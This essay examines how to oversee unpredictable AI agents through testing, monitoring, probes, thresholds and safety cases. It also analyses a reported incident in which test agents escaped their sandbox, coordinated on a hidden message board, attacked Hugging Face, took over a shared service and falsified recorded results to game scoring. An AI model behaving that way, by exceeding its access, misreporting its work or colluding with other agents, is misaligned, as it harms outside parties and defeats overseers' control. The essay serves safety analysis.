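Running a model repeatedly is the natural way to measure unpredictability from sampling, and a developer can use the results to set a release limit, such as no more than one unauthorised action in 100,000 runs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they move an agent from a closed pilot into production. They point to aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing alone could hardly show that an agent meets such a limit, because by the rule of three, showing that it fails at most once in a billion runs would take 3 billion runs without a failure. The result would also apply only to the mix of inputs in the test.

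Records from real use can extend the evidence only if they include how much people used the system. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI incidents usually leave this out. Without it, nobody can calculate a failure rate, because twenty reported failures might come from 1,000 tasks or from a billion.

When a harmful behaviour is too rare to appear in tests, a developer can monitor for it while the agent is in use. Suppose 1 in 10,000 runs is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of the harmful runs and 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs, the monitor will catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Someone has to check all of these alerts, and only about 9% of them are real. Monitoring also detects the behaviour only after it has begun, so it is useful only if people or software can respond before the harm is done.

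Inspecting a model's internals and training data could reveal a trigger before anyone sets it off. A developer might check for features like the toxic persona, or screen training data with persona vectors. Another common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Kendiukhov explains that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The model may not use it, and a powerful probe may be computing the property itself. Changing the activations, as in the steering experiments, can show whether the information matters, but tracing a mechanism this way takes a lot of manual work. Researchers also need access to the model, and they are unlikely to find a problem they haven't thought to look for.

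To catch abilities that appear abruptly, developers can test a model repeatedly during training and stop well short of the level they consider dangerous. The tests may have to be frequent. Kendiukhov describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer suddenly became better at learning from its prompt between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. A developer who tested only every 100 billion tokens would detect this ability only after the sudden improvement was over.

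Fine-tuning can give some warning of new abilities. If a developer had used Snell and colleagues' method every time training compute doubled, at least one forecast would have come early enough on three of their four benchmarks. On the fourth, the ability could have appeared between two tests. Each round of testing takes compute and may delay training, and a wide safety margin can hold back a model that would have been safe. Tests also miss abilities that nobody thought to test for.

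### Competing priorities

Rabanser and colleagues would put reliability first, but they treat safety violations as a hard constraint and keep them out of the overall reliability average. Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of the violations)

An agent that causes harm of the highest severity, 1, in 1% of its runs has a safety score of 0.99. So does an agent that commits minor violations, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of its runs. Because the safety score is an average, keeping it separate doesn't fully solve the problem. A limit for each level of severity, such as no severe violations in a stated number of runs, would distinguish the two agents.

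They also warn that a consistent and well-calibrated agent can still pursue goals that conflict with what its user wants. In that case, making it more reliable could make it more dangerous.

Hägele and colleagues favour work on preventing accidents and on badly specified goals, while critics such as RobertM are more worried about systematic misalignment.

The critics' concern is stronger when many copies of a model run at once. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 1% chance of failing, about 10 will fail, and almost never more than 25. If all the copies share a trigger that has a 1% chance of occurring, the average number of failures is also 10, but either none will fail or all 1,000 will. An operator can plan for about 10 failures much more easily than for 1,000 at once.

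AI companies' frontier safety policies start from capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR proposed the idea in 2023 and that twelve such policies now exist. The policies generally provide for tests during training and before and after deployment.

A threshold is useful because nobody has to predict what a model below it will tend to do. A model that can't carry out a serious cyberattack won't do so by accident or on purpose. Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer has to show that the model won't use the ability or that the safeguards would stop it, which requires evidence about the model's behaviour.

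### Harm, reversibility and time

Which kind of unpredictability matters most depends on how much harm a failure could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether overseers can get the missing information before they have to decide.

If an agent that issues refunds gets 1% of them wrong at random, and each mistake costs $50 on average, then 10,000 refunds will include about 100 mistakes, costing about $5,000 in total. The company can correct many of them later. A test of 500 runs would estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. Sampling is a sensible target for oversight in this case, and a study of the model's internals would probably not be worth the money.

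If the same model can run code on computers connected to the internet, a failure could harm people who never agreed to use it, and nobody can take back private data once it has leaked. More runs would give a better estimate of the average failure rate but might never include the situation that leads to an attack. The overseer should put more effort into finding such situations and limiting what the agent can reach. Limits on access are especially useful because they reduce the harm from any failure, including one nobody can predict.

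The choice of oversight measure depends partly on how long it takes to reduce the uncertainty. An evaluator can estimate a success rate more precisely within hours by running more tests, but she could search for an unknown trigger for months and still not know whether one exists. Smaller models give partial information about a model that a developer hasn't trained yet. When evaluators can't get the information in time, the options are to delay the decision or give the model less access.

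By these criteria, random variation needs routine testing but shouldn't be the main target of oversight for the most capable agents. It is the easiest kind of unpredictability to measure, and independent errors rarely occur all at once. Unknown triggers are harder to find and can affect every copy of a model. The main exception is an irreversible action with severe consequences, where even a small random error rate may be too high.

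### What rules and company policies cover

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers catastrophic risks under the Californian law and systemic risks under the EU AI Act. Its risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models deployed inside the company, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

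This extension matters because a model can do harm before release. A developer that assesses a model only when it is ready for customers will miss any harm it does during training or internal tests.

A safety case can bring different kinds of evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. Pan and colleagues describe a similar document for reliability, which states the operating conditions and the changes that would make its evidence outdated.

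For the agent that errs at random, the developer could base a safety case on a measured error rate and a vote. For the agent that always fails on certain inputs, the developer would have to show that those inputs won't occur or that the failures can't do serious harm. In a safety case for training, the developer would also have to argue that its own tests are safe to run.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), Lehane said that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules based on models' capabilities, and would support state legislation until then. Such rules can identify the models that need stricter treatment, but regulators would still have to decide what evidence about those models' behaviour is good enough.

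### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether agents can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company ran the test with reduced safeguards to find out what its models could do. An internal research model did most of the damage, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

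OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, the agents used a shared software service as a message board, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, obtaining some private data.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes several earlier signs.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
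| 8–13 May | Agents that couldn't complete their tasks tried to reach outside resources and left notes for each other | The report mentions no response at the time |
| About 26 May | Agents got onto the internet without permission | An internal team saw this and some of the messages |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
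| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the shared service fail | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, made repairs and let testing resume on 7 July |

Staff could have foreseen that agents would use the service to communicate and reach the internet, because agents had already done both. But the people in charge of the response in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says some of the early signs should have led to a faster response.

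Another clue came from earlier test results, in which no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. The test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

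Repeated runs had therefore shown which tasks were riskiest, but not what harm would follow. A developer could have removed those tasks, or rewarded agents for reporting that a task was impossible. OpenAI says it is now expanding training that rewards agents for stopping safely.

When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply, which anyone watching only the overall rate would have missed.

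Such signs are easier to find after an incident. OpenAI used what it learned from the breach to improve its monitors, and reported that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The monitors it had before the breach might not have done as well. The chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, were not running on these tests.

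One of the outside investigators later wrote a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. An outsider in June had no access to the messages and alerts that OpenAI's staff had seen, so the investigator's surprise doesn't show that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

### What arose between the agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

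The agents divided up the work. One became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Others persuaded agents with little time left on their own tasks to run experiments likely to ruin those agents' chances of success. METR concludes that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Tests of single agents could therefore have underestimated what the group could do.

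Agents also adopted goals from each other. In one case, an agent recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first agent treated this as permission.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and well under a tenth of them joined the attack. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% quickly joined. An agent's behaviour was hard to predict when it started its task and much easier to predict once it had become part of the group.

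This undermines any estimate that treats the agents as independent. In an invented example, each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way onto the internet. If they work separately, 1.2 of them will succeed on average, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or 70%. If the first to succeed tells the others how, there is a 70% chance that all 1,200 gain access, and the average rises from 1.2 to about 840.

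Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. Refusals had less effect than discoveries because each refusal removed only one agent, while a useful discovery could help the whole group.

### Applying the criteria to the breach

By late May, agents had already crossed their containment boundary. The possible harm was large, and leaked data could not be recovered. OpenAI could also have read the messages that agents had left to learn more before continuing. All three criteria therefore favoured stopping the affected runs and fixing the containment first. The case was even clearer on 27 June, when responders had traced the activity to a cyberattack test. More runs would have given a better estimate of how often agents escaped, but each would have risked another escape.

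The usual safeguards would probably have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that giving the agents the instructions and software used in its products could make attacks on outside systems more than 100 times less likely. In the invented example, a hundredfold reduction would lower the chance of at least one escape from 70% to 1.2%. With 30,000 agents, that chance would still be 26%, so an operator would also need to prevent one agent's discovery from reaching the rest.

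The reports differ on how far a monitor could have trusted the records of agents' actions. METR found that agents had falsified the recorded result of at least one action in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, mostly in small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders or monitors. According to both reports, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scoring and discussed this openly in their reasoning. Chain-of-thought monitoring would therefore have worked better here than it might against a model that hid its intentions.

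OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused some training, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published its report on 26 August. OpenAI says these measures have been expensive and have delayed research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its safety rules.

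The breach supports part of what Hägele and colleagues recommend, because reward hacking was central to it. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions. Many of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

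But the breach looks more like what the critics fear than like an accident that serves no goal. Hundreds of agents worked for days towards an aim that OpenAI had not intended, even though they often got in each other's way. The aim seems to have come from the test, however, so the incident is weak evidence that the model had a lasting goal of its own.

Better reliability scores would not necessarily have prevented the incident, since the agents on the board behaved all too consistently. Capability thresholds didn't prevent it either. OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym to decide what safeguards a model needs, and this model caused the damage while the company was still testing it.

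Much of the evidence about earlier warnings comes from OpenAI alone. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and used about $400,000 in free computing credits, but they agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. If the logs also recorded how many runs had no incident, overseers could begin to estimate how common this behaviour is.
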